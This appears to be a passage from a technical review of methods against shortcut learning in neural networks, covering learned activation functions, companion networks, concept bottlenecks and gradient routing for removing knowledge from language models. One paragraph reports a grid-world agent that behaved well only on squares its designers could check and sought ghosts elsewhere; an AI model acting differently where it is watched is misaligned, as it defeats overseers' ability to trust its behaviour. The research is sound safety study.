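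The experiment also does not show whether an activation function can separate features that overlap. The digit and the photograph occupy different parts of the collage, and the shortcut test in *Neural Redshift* put the colour in a band beside the digit. In a coloured digit, however, colour and shape share the same pixels.

### Why no single bias suits all data

The older theorem that Goldblum and colleagues discuss implies that no inductive bias is best for every possible problem. Suppose three unseen examples each have one of two labels. If all eight possible labellings are equally likely, every prediction rule labels 1.5 of the examples correctly on average. A rule can do better only if some labellings are more likely than others.

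Teney and colleagues agree with Goldblum and colleagues that a preference for simplicity works well on average for real problems. But they argue that some real tasks need something else, and their evidence comes from more than 20 datasets:

- **Image classification.** Learned functions were barely better than ReLU. When the search started from a ReLU, it arrived at a curve much like GELU, a smoothed ReLU that is already in wide use.
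- **Image regression.** The network had to output the class number as a single value, which requires sharper changes. Accuracy on house numbers rose from 42.9% to 54.1%.
- **Tables.** On 16 datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned functions closed the gap. The level of complexity that gave the best accuracy varied between datasets.
- **Arithmetic.** On addition with remainders, networks with a learned function reached high test accuracy about ten times as fast.

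A bias that helps on one dataset can hurt on another. In the regression tests, the activation function learned on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy there from 16.1% to 22.6% but lowered accuracy on MNIST from 76.7% to 57.6%. But related tasks can share a bias. A single function learned on all 22 arithmetic tasks averaged 61.5% across them, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. Functions learned on just one task averaged 54.0% across the whole set.

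The collages are a stricter example of this argument, because even with the same training images, the best bias depends on whether the label is supposed to describe the digit or the photograph.

### Larger models

The nested loops require too much computation for large networks. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, replaced them with a single training run that fits the weights on most of the data and the spline on a held-out part, for example 20%. Several networks with different random weights share the spline so that it does not become specific to one of them.

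They applied this to small transformers. On digit-by-digit addition and on nested arithmetic, the learned functions made training two to three times as fast, but few of the benefits carried over to other tasks. For a copying task, they trained the weights on sequences of 2 to 10 symbols and the spline on sequences of 2 to 15. Transformers trained with the resulting function copied longer sequences more accurately. As with the collages, the held-out data contained information about the desired behaviour that the main training data lacked.

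The gains on ordinary text were small but transferred better. A function learned on a two-layer language model reduced the validation loss of a 12-layer model with 162 million weights from 3.72 to 3.68. The learned function, a spline, nearly tripled the larger model's training time compared with ReLU, but a polynomial approximation performed almost as well and took about 4% longer than ReLU. None of these experiments tested whether a model relied on a spurious feature.

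Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, used language models to write candidate functions as computer code. They trained small networks with each candidate on synthetic problems and scored them on inputs outside the training range. One of the best functions was

$$\text{GELU}(x)\left(1 + \frac{\sin(\pi x)}{2\pi x}\right).$$

The activation function scored 0.887 on a benchmark where networks learn classical algorithms and are then tested on larger problems, compared with 0.874 for GELU and 0.862 for ReLU. Its ImageNet accuracy was 73.9%, between ReLU's 73.5% and GELU's 74.5%.

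Another candidate had less than a third of ReLU's test loss on the synthetic problems but reached only 61.0% on ImageNet. It had overfit to the problems used to select it. An activation function learned from a single validation set could fail in the same way.

Chang and colleagues adjusted the preference for simplicity in larger image models, called CLIP models, and then fine-tuned them. Models with a stronger preference were more accurate on images that differed from the training data, including photographs from wildlife cameras. Models with a weaker preference were more resistant to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors. In the collages, by contrast, the network needed a different bias from ReLU's to use the more complex feature. Engineers therefore need to know what kind of change to expect in the data before deciding whether to strengthen or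 weaken the preference for simplicity.

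## Giving shortcuts and known concepts their own part of the network

Changing an activation function alters a preference that applies to every feature. A more targeted approach gives the shortcut its own part of the network, which engineers can discard after training. OccamNets do this with exit 0. *VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) brings together twelve methods for reducing bias in image classifiers, eight of which use a model or branch to capture the bias.

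Ordinary training does not confine a shortcut to particular layers. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained pairs of networks side by side, one on images with a spurious feature and one on images where that feature was uninformative. They shared some blocks of layers between the two networks to measure how much each block contributed to the loss of accuracy. Across four architectures and three datasets, including Waterbirds, no single block explained the whole effect. Early layers mostly encoded the spurious feature, while later layers mostly lost the core feature. A designer who wants the shortcut in one place therefore has to force it there. Wang and colleagues' causal attention module does this by using a complementary attention map to capture the misleading context.

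### A small network that learns the shortcut

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, train a small network and a large one together, on the assumption that shortcuts are simpler than the patterns that hold up elsewhere. Each network gives a probability for every label. If $f_l(x)$ comes from the small network, $f_h(x)$ from the large one, and $p_y$ is the share of each label in the training data, the combined prediction is

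$$\hat{y}^e = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log f_h(x) + \log f_l(x) + \log p_y\big).$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy of this combined prediction plus 0.2 times the cross-entropy of the small network's own prediction. The extra term rewards the small network for learning every pattern it can represent, so simple patterns tend to end up there. After training, the large network makes predictions alone.

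The companion works by shrinking the gradient that the large network receives from easy examples. For each image, cross-entropy raises the large network's score for the correct label with a strength of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the combined probability of that label. Suppose that there are two equally common labels, that the small network has learned to detect water, and that the large network has learned nothing yet:

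| Quantity | Gull over the sea | Gull in a forest |
|---|---|---|
| Small network's probability for "waterbird" | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Large network's probability for "waterbird" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Combined probability | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Push on the large network if it trains alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Push on the large network with the companion | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If the large network trained alone on Waterbirds, the 1,057 waterbirds on water would give it a total push of about 529, and the 56 on land only 28. With the companion, each group contributes about 53, even without group labels.

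The large network could still learn the background. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues refit the last layer of each network on every batch, so that each makes the best prediction it can from its own features before the two are combined. If both networks encode the background, the combined prediction counts the same evidence twice. For a background that predicts the label correctly 95% of the time, odds of 19 to 1 become 361 to 1, or 99.7% confidence, and the loss on the exceptions rises sharply. Training can reduce that loss by removing the background from one of the networks.

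The next table compares the method with ordinary training and with a companion that experts designed for the known shortcut. All the tests contain examples where the shortcut is useless or misleading.

| Test | Ordinary training | Mixed-capacity ensemble | Expert-designed companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 67.8% | 81.2% | 84.6% |
| Questions about images | 57.7% | 68.4% | 70.3% |
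| Whether one sentence follows from another | 75.6% | 77.6% | 79.8% |
| Animals with misleading backgrounds | 78.4% | 80.0% | 87.7% |

The questions come from Agrawal and colleagues' benchmark, where the most common answers differ between the training and test sets. The ensemble closed most of the gap on this benchmark, and its accuracy on questions with the usual answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.0%. On the animal photographs, it closed less than a fifth of the gap, and the independence step slightly reduced accuracy. Clark and colleagues chose the factor of 0.2 using examples from the shifted test distributions, but the same value worked for every task.

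### Companions that set the weights of examples

A companion network can also be used to set how much each training example counts. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) trains two networks of the same size at once. One of them, the biased network, uses the loss $(1 - p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability it assigns to the correct label. The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$. If $q$ is 0.7, an image with $p = 0.95$ keeps 96% of its cross-entropy gradient and one with $p = 0.05$ keeps 12%. Training therefore reinforces whatever the biased network learned early, which is usually the shortcut.

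The main network uses ordinary cross-entropy (CE) but multiplies the loss on each image by

$$W(x) = \frac{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \mathrm{CE}(f_D(x), y)},$$

where $f_B$ is the biased network and $f_D$ the main one. With the probabilities in the example above, the gull over the sea gets a weight of 0.07 and the gull in the forest 0.81.

On a Colored MNIST training set where colour matched the digit 99.5% of the time, the method raised accuracy on test images with unrelated colours from 35.3% to 63.4%. The gain depended on the modified loss. On a version with 99% matching colours, accuracy was 74.0% with that loss, 49.9% when the companion used ordinary cross-entropy, and 50.3% with no companion. In the CelebA hair-colour task, accuracy on bias-conflicting faces rose from 52.5% to 81.2%. Group DRO, which needs gender labels for training, reached 83.4%.

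Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, rely on the companion network's small size instead of a special loss. They argue that a very simple solution to a hard problem is probably a shortcut. They first train a network with a single convolutional layer, then give each image a weight of $1 - p$ when training a 56-layer network. They tested this on all 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, after adding a short coloured line or a faint noise pattern to 30% of the images. Using the image weights from the small network, they could identify which images contained the line with 91.5% accuracy. With weights from a full-size companion, accuracy was 70.0%, no better than assuming that no image contained the line.

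Both methods end in reweighting, but the companion replaces the group labels that reweighting would otherwise need.

Recent evidence suggests that a small model can rely on a shortcut that a slightly larger one avoids. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) trained small transformers on a parity task in which position served as a shortcut. When the imbalance strongly favoured the shortcut, a one-layer model was only 4.4% accurate on examples where the shortcut contradicted the label, so it had learned almost nothing else. Two-layer models, however, generalised better as the imbalance grew. Adding a single layer can therefore make a network too strong to serve as a companion.

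### When the core feature is the easy one

If the companion learns the core feature, these methods hinder the main network. For example, if the small network in the ensemble recognises gulls instead of water, it gives both gulls a 0.95 probability of being a "waterbird", and the gradient to the large network falls to 0.05 for both. Most of the remaining gradient comes from birds that are hard to recognise, for which the background may be the best clue.

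Ordinary training already works well in this situation. Nam and colleagues reversed the Colored MNIST task, so that colour was the label and the digit was the spurious feature. A plain network reached 99.97% accuracy when trained on the biased data and 100.0% when trained on unbiased data. In Lin and colleagues' reversed dataset, where colour is also the causal feature, learning from failure lowered accuracy by about six percentage points.

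A companion can also learn too much when the shortcut is easier. Clark and colleagues found that their ensemble often did worse than ordinary training when both networks had the same capacity. Training the small network alone first always gave poor results, sometimes close to chance, probably because that network had learned far more than the shortcut. Dagaev and colleagues saw less benefit on pairs of classes that are easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships, and they acknowledge that no simple procedure guarantees a suitable companion.

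They also suggest using the small network to detect shortcuts, since a high score from it on a supposedly hard task may indicate one. On coloured digits, a model with no hidden layers reached 97.0% and a large network reached 99.9%, but the large network fell to 38.4% on ordinary digits. However, the simple model also reached 90.8% when trained and tested on ordinary digits, so a high score can just mean that the task is easy.

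Rodriguez-Alvarez (2026), in *Fairness is Not Flat*, automates a similar check for data in tables. A network without hidden layers predicts the label from a weighted sum of the inputs, and the method deletes any input whose weight is more than twice the average size:

$$|w_i| > \frac{2}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|.$$

In predicting income from census data, the weight for capital gains was 23.63, above the threshold of 8.71. A larger network then trained without that input. Changing a person's marital status to "husband" altered 7.66% of its predictions, compared with 21.18% for a network that used all the inputs.

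That reduction is interesting because the network still had access to marital status. But a large weight shows only that an input is useful to a linear model, not that its link to the label is spurious. Capital gains are a form of income, so they may well be a core feature for this task. Weights also depend on the inputs' units, so the test is meaningful only if the inputs have comparable scales.

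Most companion methods need some bias-conflicting examples too. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) point out in *Out of Spuriousity* that if the companion fits every training image, it leaves no errors from which to infer the rare groups. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds did fit every training image. *BiasEdit* (2026) reports that when training sets contained no bias-conflicting examples, competing methods often scored below chance on them. Still, emphasising hard images can sometimes help without clear exceptions. Learning from failure raised accuracy on BAR from 51.9% to 63.0%, although BAR's training set contains only typical scenes.

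### Separating the shortcut from the main representation

A network can calculate the shortcut's contribution and subtract it, rather than relying on the loss to divide the learning between its parts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes such a design from *Contextual Debiasing for Visual Recognition With Causal Mechanisms* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), in which one classifier learns the misleading context and the network subtracts the result from the features its main layers produce.

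Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out*, give an explicit formula. Their companion receives only counts of how often pairs of brightness values appear next to each other, which describe texture but not shape. Let $F_G$ be the predictions from the companion for a batch of images and $F_A$ the predictions from both networks together. Their method, HEX, trains on

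$$F_L = \left(I - F_G (F_G^\top F_G)^{-1} F_G^\top\right) F_A,$$

which removes everything in $F_A$ that is a linear function of the companion's predictions. After training, the main network predicts without the companion's input.

The effect of this projection depends on how closely the two features are linked. Suppose the bird and the background are each coded as $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land, and the combined prediction is $2 \times \text{background} + \text{bird}$. If the two match in 95% of a balanced batch and the companion outputs the background, the projection leaves $\text{bird} - 0.9 \times \text{background}$. This is $\pm 0.1$ when the bird and background match and $\pm 1.9$ when they differ, and its sign always identifies the bird. If the two match in every image, the projection leaves zero and the network has nothing to learn from.

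The companion must also be unable to detect the core feature. In a test on four collections of digits, the texture companion's features identified an image's collection 73.8% of the time but the digit only 16.1% of the time, compared with 44.7% for the digit using an ordinary layer's features. When an ordinary layer replaced the texture companion in a facial-expression task, accuracy fell faster as the link between background and label grew stronger. HEX lowers accuracy when the background remains useful. On photographs of office objects, it raised accuracy from 11.2% to 14.7% on a test set with unfamiliar backgrounds but reduced it from 40.5% to 34.3% on one with familiar backgrounds.

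Tsoy and Konstantinov found that shortcuts can involve several levels of a network, so one subtraction at the end may not be enough. *Partition-and-Debias* (2023) uses separate encoders for core and spurious features, each with four blocks, and attaches a pair of classifiers after every block.

Features may even be separable after ordinary training. Le and colleagues freeze a trained network's weights and learn a mask that decides which connections to keep. They first group images that the network represents similarly, since such images often share a spurious feature. They then train the mask to break up those groups and bring images of the same class together. On Waterbirds, CelebA and a skin-cancer dataset, the resulting subnetworks had better worst-group accuracy than other methods that don't use group labels. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) applies a similar mask to whole neurons or filters,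 also without changing the original weights. So even a shortcut spread across many layers can depend on connections that an engineer can remove.

### Training a branch to fail

An adversarial branch uses a known spurious feature in the opposite way. The shared layers feed both a classifier for the label and a second head that predicts the spurious feature, such as the background. Each training image usually needs a label for both. With weights $\theta_f$ in the shared layers, $\theta_y$ in the classifier and $\theta_s$ in the second head, the objective is

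$$\min_{\theta_f, \theta_y}\; \max_{\theta_s}\; L_y(\theta_f, \theta_y) - \lambda L_s(\theta_f, \theta_s).$$

Here $L_y$ and $L_s$ are the losses for the label and the spurious feature, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the second matters. In each step, the second head changes its weights to predict the background better. The shared layers update with the reversed gradient,

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\left(\nabla_{\theta_f} L_y - \lambda \nabla_{\theta_f} L_s\right),$$

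which makes the background harder to predict while keeping the label easy to predict. After training, engineers discard the second head.

*Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization* (2021) replaces the head's error with an estimate of the mutual information between a label representation and a bias representation, which is zero only if the two are statistically independent. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) instead puts the adversary before the classifier. A small "lens" network edits each image to make it harder to classify, with a penalty for large edits, so it should mainly remove simple cues. Training tended to oscillate because the classifier stopped using a shortcut once the lens removed it, and the lens then stopped removing it. The classifier was also given the original image to try to prevent this.

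A head can fail even when the information is still there. For example, if a head choosing between two backgrounds names the wrong one 90% of the time, reversing its answers gives the right one 90% of the time.

The head may also be too simple. Suppose two units in the shared layers each output $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and their product is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. A linear head trained on these units with cross-entropy gives each background a probability of 50%, but a head with a hidden layer can recover the background perfectly. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) makes the same distinction for methods that remove directions from a representation until a linear classifier fails. These methods make an attribute linearly unpredictable, but a nonlinear classifier may still recover it, and they can also remove information that the task needs. A better test is to freeze the shared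 layers and train new, larger heads on them, though even if those heads fail, the background may still be encoded in a more complicated way.

Visual evidence is even weaker. *Benign Shortcut for Debiasing* (2023) adds artificial shortcut features during training and removes them afterwards. In a two-dimensional plot of the network's representation of CelebA faces, men and women no longer formed separate regions. But such a plot leaves out most of the representation, which could still contain gender information that a classifier would find.

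The correlation between the label and the spurious feature also causes a problem. In Waterbirds, if a network recognised every bird correctly, the second head could predict the background with 95% accuracy from the bird alone. Making the head fail completely would require the shared layers to discard information about the bird. One solution is to give the head the true label, so that it measures only what the representation reveals about the background beyond what the label already does. Clark and colleagues tried such an adversary to make their two networks independent. It reached 80.6% on the coloured backgrounds and 66.1% on the questions about images, slightly below their own method, even though they tuned it separately for each task.

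### Making predictions pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model gives a separate output to each property that people consider relevant. For birds, these might include webbed feet, a hooked bill and long legs. One part of the network, $g$, computes a score for each concept from the image, and a second part, $f$, predicts the label from those scores alone. If $c_k$ is the correct value of concept $k$ and $\hat{c}_k = g_k(x)$ is its score, a typical loss is

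$$L = L_y\big(f(\hat{c}), y\big) + \lambda \sum_k L_c(\hat{c}_k, c_k).$$

Because background is not on the list, the label classifier has no direct access to it. A person can also inspect the scores and correct any that are wrong. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists such corrections among the few methods that work after training.

The part of the network that computes the concepts can still use a shortcut. In Waterbirds, images with water in the background usually show birds with webbed feet, so the background predicts that concept nearly as well as it predicts the label. If a network marked "webbed feet" whenever it detected water, its label predictions would still depend on the background, even though they appeared to be based on the bird's feet.

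Other information can also leak through the exact values of the scores. Suppose the score for webbed feet is 0.93 for waterbirds over the sea and 0.87 for waterbirds in a forest. Both scores correctly indicate webbed feet, but a classifier with a threshold at 0.90 can recover the background. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 prevents this, but it also discards the network's legitimate uncertainty. Even then, a pattern of wrongly predicted concepts could still reveal the background.

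A list of concepts is rarely complete, so some designs add a residual path that carries unnamed features directly to the label classifier. But the easiest unnamed feature to learn may be the shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a version that discourages correlations between the residual path and the named concepts. This should discourage the shortcut, because a shortcut that predicts the label will usually correlate with the concepts too. But it also discourages unnamed core features, such as the shape of the tail, for the same reason.

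Removing the correlation may not remove the shortcut either. Suppose the background $s$ ($+1$ for water, $-1$ for land) and the concept $c$ each take the values $+1$ and $-1$ equally often, and they match 95% of the time. The residual path could carry $r = s - 0.9c$, which has zero correlation with $c$ but always has the same sign as $s$, so it still reveals the background. A penalty on stronger forms of dependence could detect this, but those are harder to estimate.

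Concept labels also take a lot of work to produce. Marking 20 concepts in each of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images would take 95,900 labels, compared with 4,795 for the backgrounds. Labelling each species once takes much less work, but the labels will be wrong for birds whose feet or bills are out of sight.

Models such as CLIP offer a cheaper way to specify a concept, because they represent text and images in the same space. Several recent methods use this in reverse. They describe a spurious feature in words, find the corresponding direction in the image representation and remove it. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested such methods on UrbanCars, a dataset of vehicles with two spurious features, the background and an object beside the vehicle. All the classifiers in the table use features from the same CLIP model:

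| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier, no correction | 38.7% |
| PRISM, spurious features proposed by a language model | 3.2% |
| PRISM, correct spurious features supplied | 17.7% |
| PRISM-mini, spurious features proposed by a language model | 11.3% |
| PRISM-mini, correct spurious features supplied | 21.0% |

Naming the right features helped, but the results were still far worse than with no correction. Mertia and colleagues suggest this is because the directions for the two spurious features overlap. The directions have a cosine similarity of 0.58, so removing one leaves about 81% of the other's length, and the classifier can rely on what remains. Removing both can destroy information about the vehicle.

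Their alternative selects pairs of images from different classes that CLIP represents as very similar. It then learns a linear map that moves the images in each pair apart while keeping images of the same class together, so nobody has to name a feature. Of the selected pairs, 94.8% shared at least one spurious feature, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. Worst-group accuracy rose to 81.2%, while the best competing method reached 61.3%. The method assumes that images from different classes look alike mainly because of spurious features. That holds in UrbanCars, but two bird species can also look alike because their bodies are similar.

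## Controlling which weights each training example can change

Companion networks and concept layers use extra outputs or loss terms to influence what each part of a network learns. Gradient routing controls the weight updates directly. Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced it in *Gradient Routing*, partly to let developers remove dangerous knowledge from language models. It might also isolate spurious features.

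A network computes its prediction in a forward pass, from the input through each layer to the output. It then computes gradients in a backward pass, from the loss back to every weight. Gradient routing alters only the backward pass. Let $v$ be a value inside the network, and let $u$ stand for each value that depends directly on it. The routed gradient for example $i$ is

$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u} \alpha^i_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

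The engineer sets the mask $\alpha^i_{(v,u)}$ for each connection and each example. Setting every mask to 1 gives ordinary training, while a mask of 0 blocks the gradient along that connection. Cloud and colleagues mostly used masks of 0 or 1 and applied them at only a few layers.

### A network with two units

Suppose that units A and B both receive the input $x = 1$ and multiply it by their weights, 0.2 and 0.1. The network adds the results, so its output is 0.3. If the target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for each weight is $0.3 - 1 = -0.7$. With a learning rate of 0.5, ordinary training adds 0.35 to both weights. They become 0.55 and 0.45, so the output is now 1. Because both weights changed, deleting B would remove only part of what the network learned from the example.

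If the engineer routes the example to B instead, A's weight stays at 0.2. B's weight rises to 0.45 in the first step and approaches 0.8 in later ones, which brings the output to 1. Deleting B then returns the output to 0.2, as if A had never been trained on the example. Because A still took part in the forward pass, B learned only what A did not already supply.

### Tests on digits, language and a grid world

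An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from that list. Cloud and colleagues trained one to compress MNIST digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16, and added a penalty on large values. To check the separation, they trained an extra decoder on each half without letting it influence the encoding. The decoder trained on the last 16 numbers could reconstruct the digits 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same output for every digit from 0 to 4. The result hardly varied across 20 runs. Training an encoding only on the digits 0 to 4 would not produce this split, because such an encoding also works well for 5 to 9.

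Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In a model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed the gradients for predicting the token "California" to a single entry in the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though the researchers had routed gradients only for "California". Adding a constant to the entry made the model write about California.

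They then tried to remove the subject of forests from a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. Of these stories, 20% mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. During training, selected tokens in those stories mainly updated extra units, which the researchers later deleted. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this removed the subject more thoroughly than leaving out the labelled stories, and the advantage remained after retraining on 64 forest stories. But when all of them were labelled, leaving them out was the most robust method. Routing also made the model worse at the remaining stories, and more so as the amount of routed data grew.

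A larger test used a model with 700 million weights and routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". After deleting the chosen units, the researchers repaired the model with 32 training steps on ordinary web text. They then retrained it on two documents from a biology collection to see how easily the knowledge returned.

| Test text | Rise in loss after deletion | Rise in loss after repair and retraining |
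|---|---|---|
| Biology documents | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| Biology documents, ignoring the 20 routed tokens | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

The deletion initially damaged the model's performance on ordinary text more than on biology. The repair reversed nearly all of the damage on ordinary text but left part of the damage on biology. The second row shows that the model had lost more than the ability to predict 20 words.

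The last experiment resembles shortcut learning more closely. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid that contains a diamond and a ghost, and the designers want it to reach the diamond. They can check which square it reached in only some episodes, and the agent can see which squares they can check. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent through rewards, the agent learned to avoid ghosts on squares the designers could check and to head for nearby ghosts elsewhere. It was relying on whether a square could be checked, which predicted the reward in training.

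For gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues gave the agent two modules, one for diamonds and one for ghosts. If an episode ended on a diamond or ghost that they could check, it updated only the matching module. Other episodes updated everything. After training, they used only the diamond module. With checks on 5% of squares, this agent did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with six times as many checks. Even with checks on 1%, it performed better than trivially. The environment is very simple, though, and the method requires the remaining module to behave sensibly by itself.

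### How unlabelled examples end up in the same place

Routing is more useful when people can label only some examples of an unwanted subject, because if they could label all of them, they could delete them instead. Routing can also affect what the network learns from the unlabelled examples, through an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on the labelled examples creates useful features in the chosen part of the network. Those features then reduce the error on related unlabelled examples, so training pushes the rest of the network less towards learning the same features.

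In the network with two units, once B's weight has reached 0.8, an unlabelled example of the same kind produces an output of 1. The error is zero, so A's weight doesn't change even though no mask protects it. If the unlabelled example arrives earlier, when B's weight is only 0.45, the output is 0.65 and both weights receive a gradient of $-0.35$, so A also learns some of the feature. Absorption is therefore likely to be partial, and to work better once the chosen part has learned from labelled examples.

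B must also take part in the forward pass. If the network switches B off for unlabelled examples, the output is 0.2 and A alone has to learn what those examples teach. Similarly, in the story experiment, a rival design called DEMix sent labelled forest stories through one module and everything else through another, and it removed the subject only when every forest story had a label. *Selective modularity* (2025), a research agenda by members of the gradient routing team, discusses the trade-off. Switching a module off during some of training prepares the network for that module's removal, but doing so on the wrong examples prevents absorption.

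Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues tested incomplete labels at a larger scale in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). Their 800-million-weight language model had separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Examples with a subject label always updated the matching module but updated the shared weights only half the time. Examples without labels used and updated all the modules and the shared weights.

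When half of the training data had no labels, the model without its modules predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. With data filtering, which leaves out the labelled examples, the figure was 85%. Neither figure could fall to zero, because general knowledge of language helps with any subject. When every example had a correct label, routing and filtering gave similar results in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, but routing produced all five versions in one training run, whereas filtering needed five.

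Roland and colleagues attribute the advantage with missing labels to absorption, but say they have not tested this directly. The agenda's other open questions include how absorption depends on the share of labelled examples and whether it extends to features that seem quite different from the labelled ones.

### Masking weights instead of activations

The original method masks the gradients of activations, which are the outputs of units, and this has two side effects. First, it changes the gradient that reaches earlier layers. Suppose an earlier weight $c = 1$ supplies the input to both A and B, whose weights are 0.2 and 0.1, and the output error is again $-0.7$. The correct gradient for $c$ is $-0.7 \times (0.2 + 0.1) = -0.21$. If a mask blocks the gradient through A, only $-0.7 \times 0.1 = -0.07$ remains, so $c$ learns as if A did not exist. Second, the mask doesn't block updates to the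 weights that carry A's output to the next layer, because their gradients don't pass through A.

In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues mask the gradients of weights instead. Their method, selective gradient masking, computes every gradient normally and then discards the ones for protected weights. In the example, $c$ would keep its correct gradient of $-0.21$ if it belonged to the removable part, while A's weight would stay fixed. They apply this in every layer of a transformer and mark a few units and attention heads, the components that compute attention, for removal. The treatment of an example depends on its label:

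| Training example | Forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | Whole network | Marked weights only |
| Confidently labelled as something else | Marked weights set to zero | All other weights |
| No confident label | Whole network | All weights |

The second row prepares the rest of the network to work alone. Suppose A's weight is 0.2 and B's is 0.8. An ordinary example gives both units the same input but has a target of 0.5. (In text, for instance, the same opening words can continue in different ways.) The output is 1, so if only A may change, training lowers its weight to $-0.3$. That corrects the output, but deleting B would then change it from 0.5 to $-0.3$. If the network instead sets B to zero for this example, training raises A's weight to 0.5, and the output remains correct after B is deleted.

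### Masking compared with filtering when labels are noisy

Shilov and colleagues first trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing Spanish. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled and measured how much these taught the part of the network that would remain. In one case, the model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion of the marked weights, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

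$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007.$$

Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the network learns normally from every example the filter misses. For the largest model, with 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish data lacked labels, and it was higher for smaller models.

The same experiments provide some direct evidence for absorption. Without any masks, Spanish test stories produced much larger gradients, relative to the size of the weights, in the marked weights than English ones did. But in the other weights, both languages produced gradients of similar size. If leakage was so low, the Spanish gradients in those weights probably had little effect on the model's Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

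When the labels covered every Spanish story, filtering removed the language at least as well as masking did. Masking also usually left the model worse at English than filtering did. With 1% of the Spanish data unlabelled, the masked model ended training about as good at English as the filtered model was 80% of the way through.

A more realistic test removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. Many articles on other subjects contain some biology, so the labels were imperfect even without artificial errors. One filter removed only biology articles, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. To compare the costs, the researchers calculated how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. On biology, this penalty was 95% or 96% for the filters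 and 99% for masking. The other subjects differed more:

| Test subject | Filter biology only | Filter biology and related fields | Selective masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related fields | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography and history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The filtered models have negative penalties because they trained on additional general articles with the computation that filtering saved. Masking therefore leaves the model with less general ability than either filter does, although a loss of 5–6% is modest. In related fields, masking preserves more knowledge than the strict filter but much less than the simple one.

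The removal was also hard to reverse. Retraining the masked model until it matched an ordinary model on biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for the strict filter. A model treated with RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of unwanted text, needed only 13 million.

In the standard set-up, the complete model, which developers might want to keep for trusted users, had a penalty of 85% on biology even before the deletion. The marked weights had therefore stored little of the knowledge that the rest could not learn. A looser version had a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% after. Masking can therefore prevent learning as well as control where it happens, and engineers have to balance the two.

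### When masking harms the rest of the network

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan report much less favourable results in *Memorization Sinks* (2025). They wanted a language model to learn general skills from repeated documents without memorising the exact text. Their training set contained 100 children's stories repeated 128 times and 20,000 stories that appeared once. As in gradient routing, they let the repeated stories update only "memorisation" units in each layer and the other stories update only the remaining units.

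This model was clearly worse on new stories than an ordinary one, even with all its units in place. Its general units could not learn from the repeated stories, which contain useful language as well as text to memorise. Deleting the memorisation units made the model worse still, and the damage grew as training went on. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to co-adaptation, meaning that the general units had learned to rely on the memorisation units. They prove that, in a simple linear network, deleting the memorisation unit does not recover the network that training without the memorised example would have produced.

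Shilov and colleagues address co-adaptation by setting marked weights to zero on ordinary examples, but this does not solve the first problem, since the rest of the network still learns nothing from examples labelled as unwanted. That probably matters less for an article about viruses than for a repeated story whose grammar and vocabulary the model should learn. The negative result is still valuable because it comes from a separate team, whereas Cloud also co-wrote the papers by Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues.

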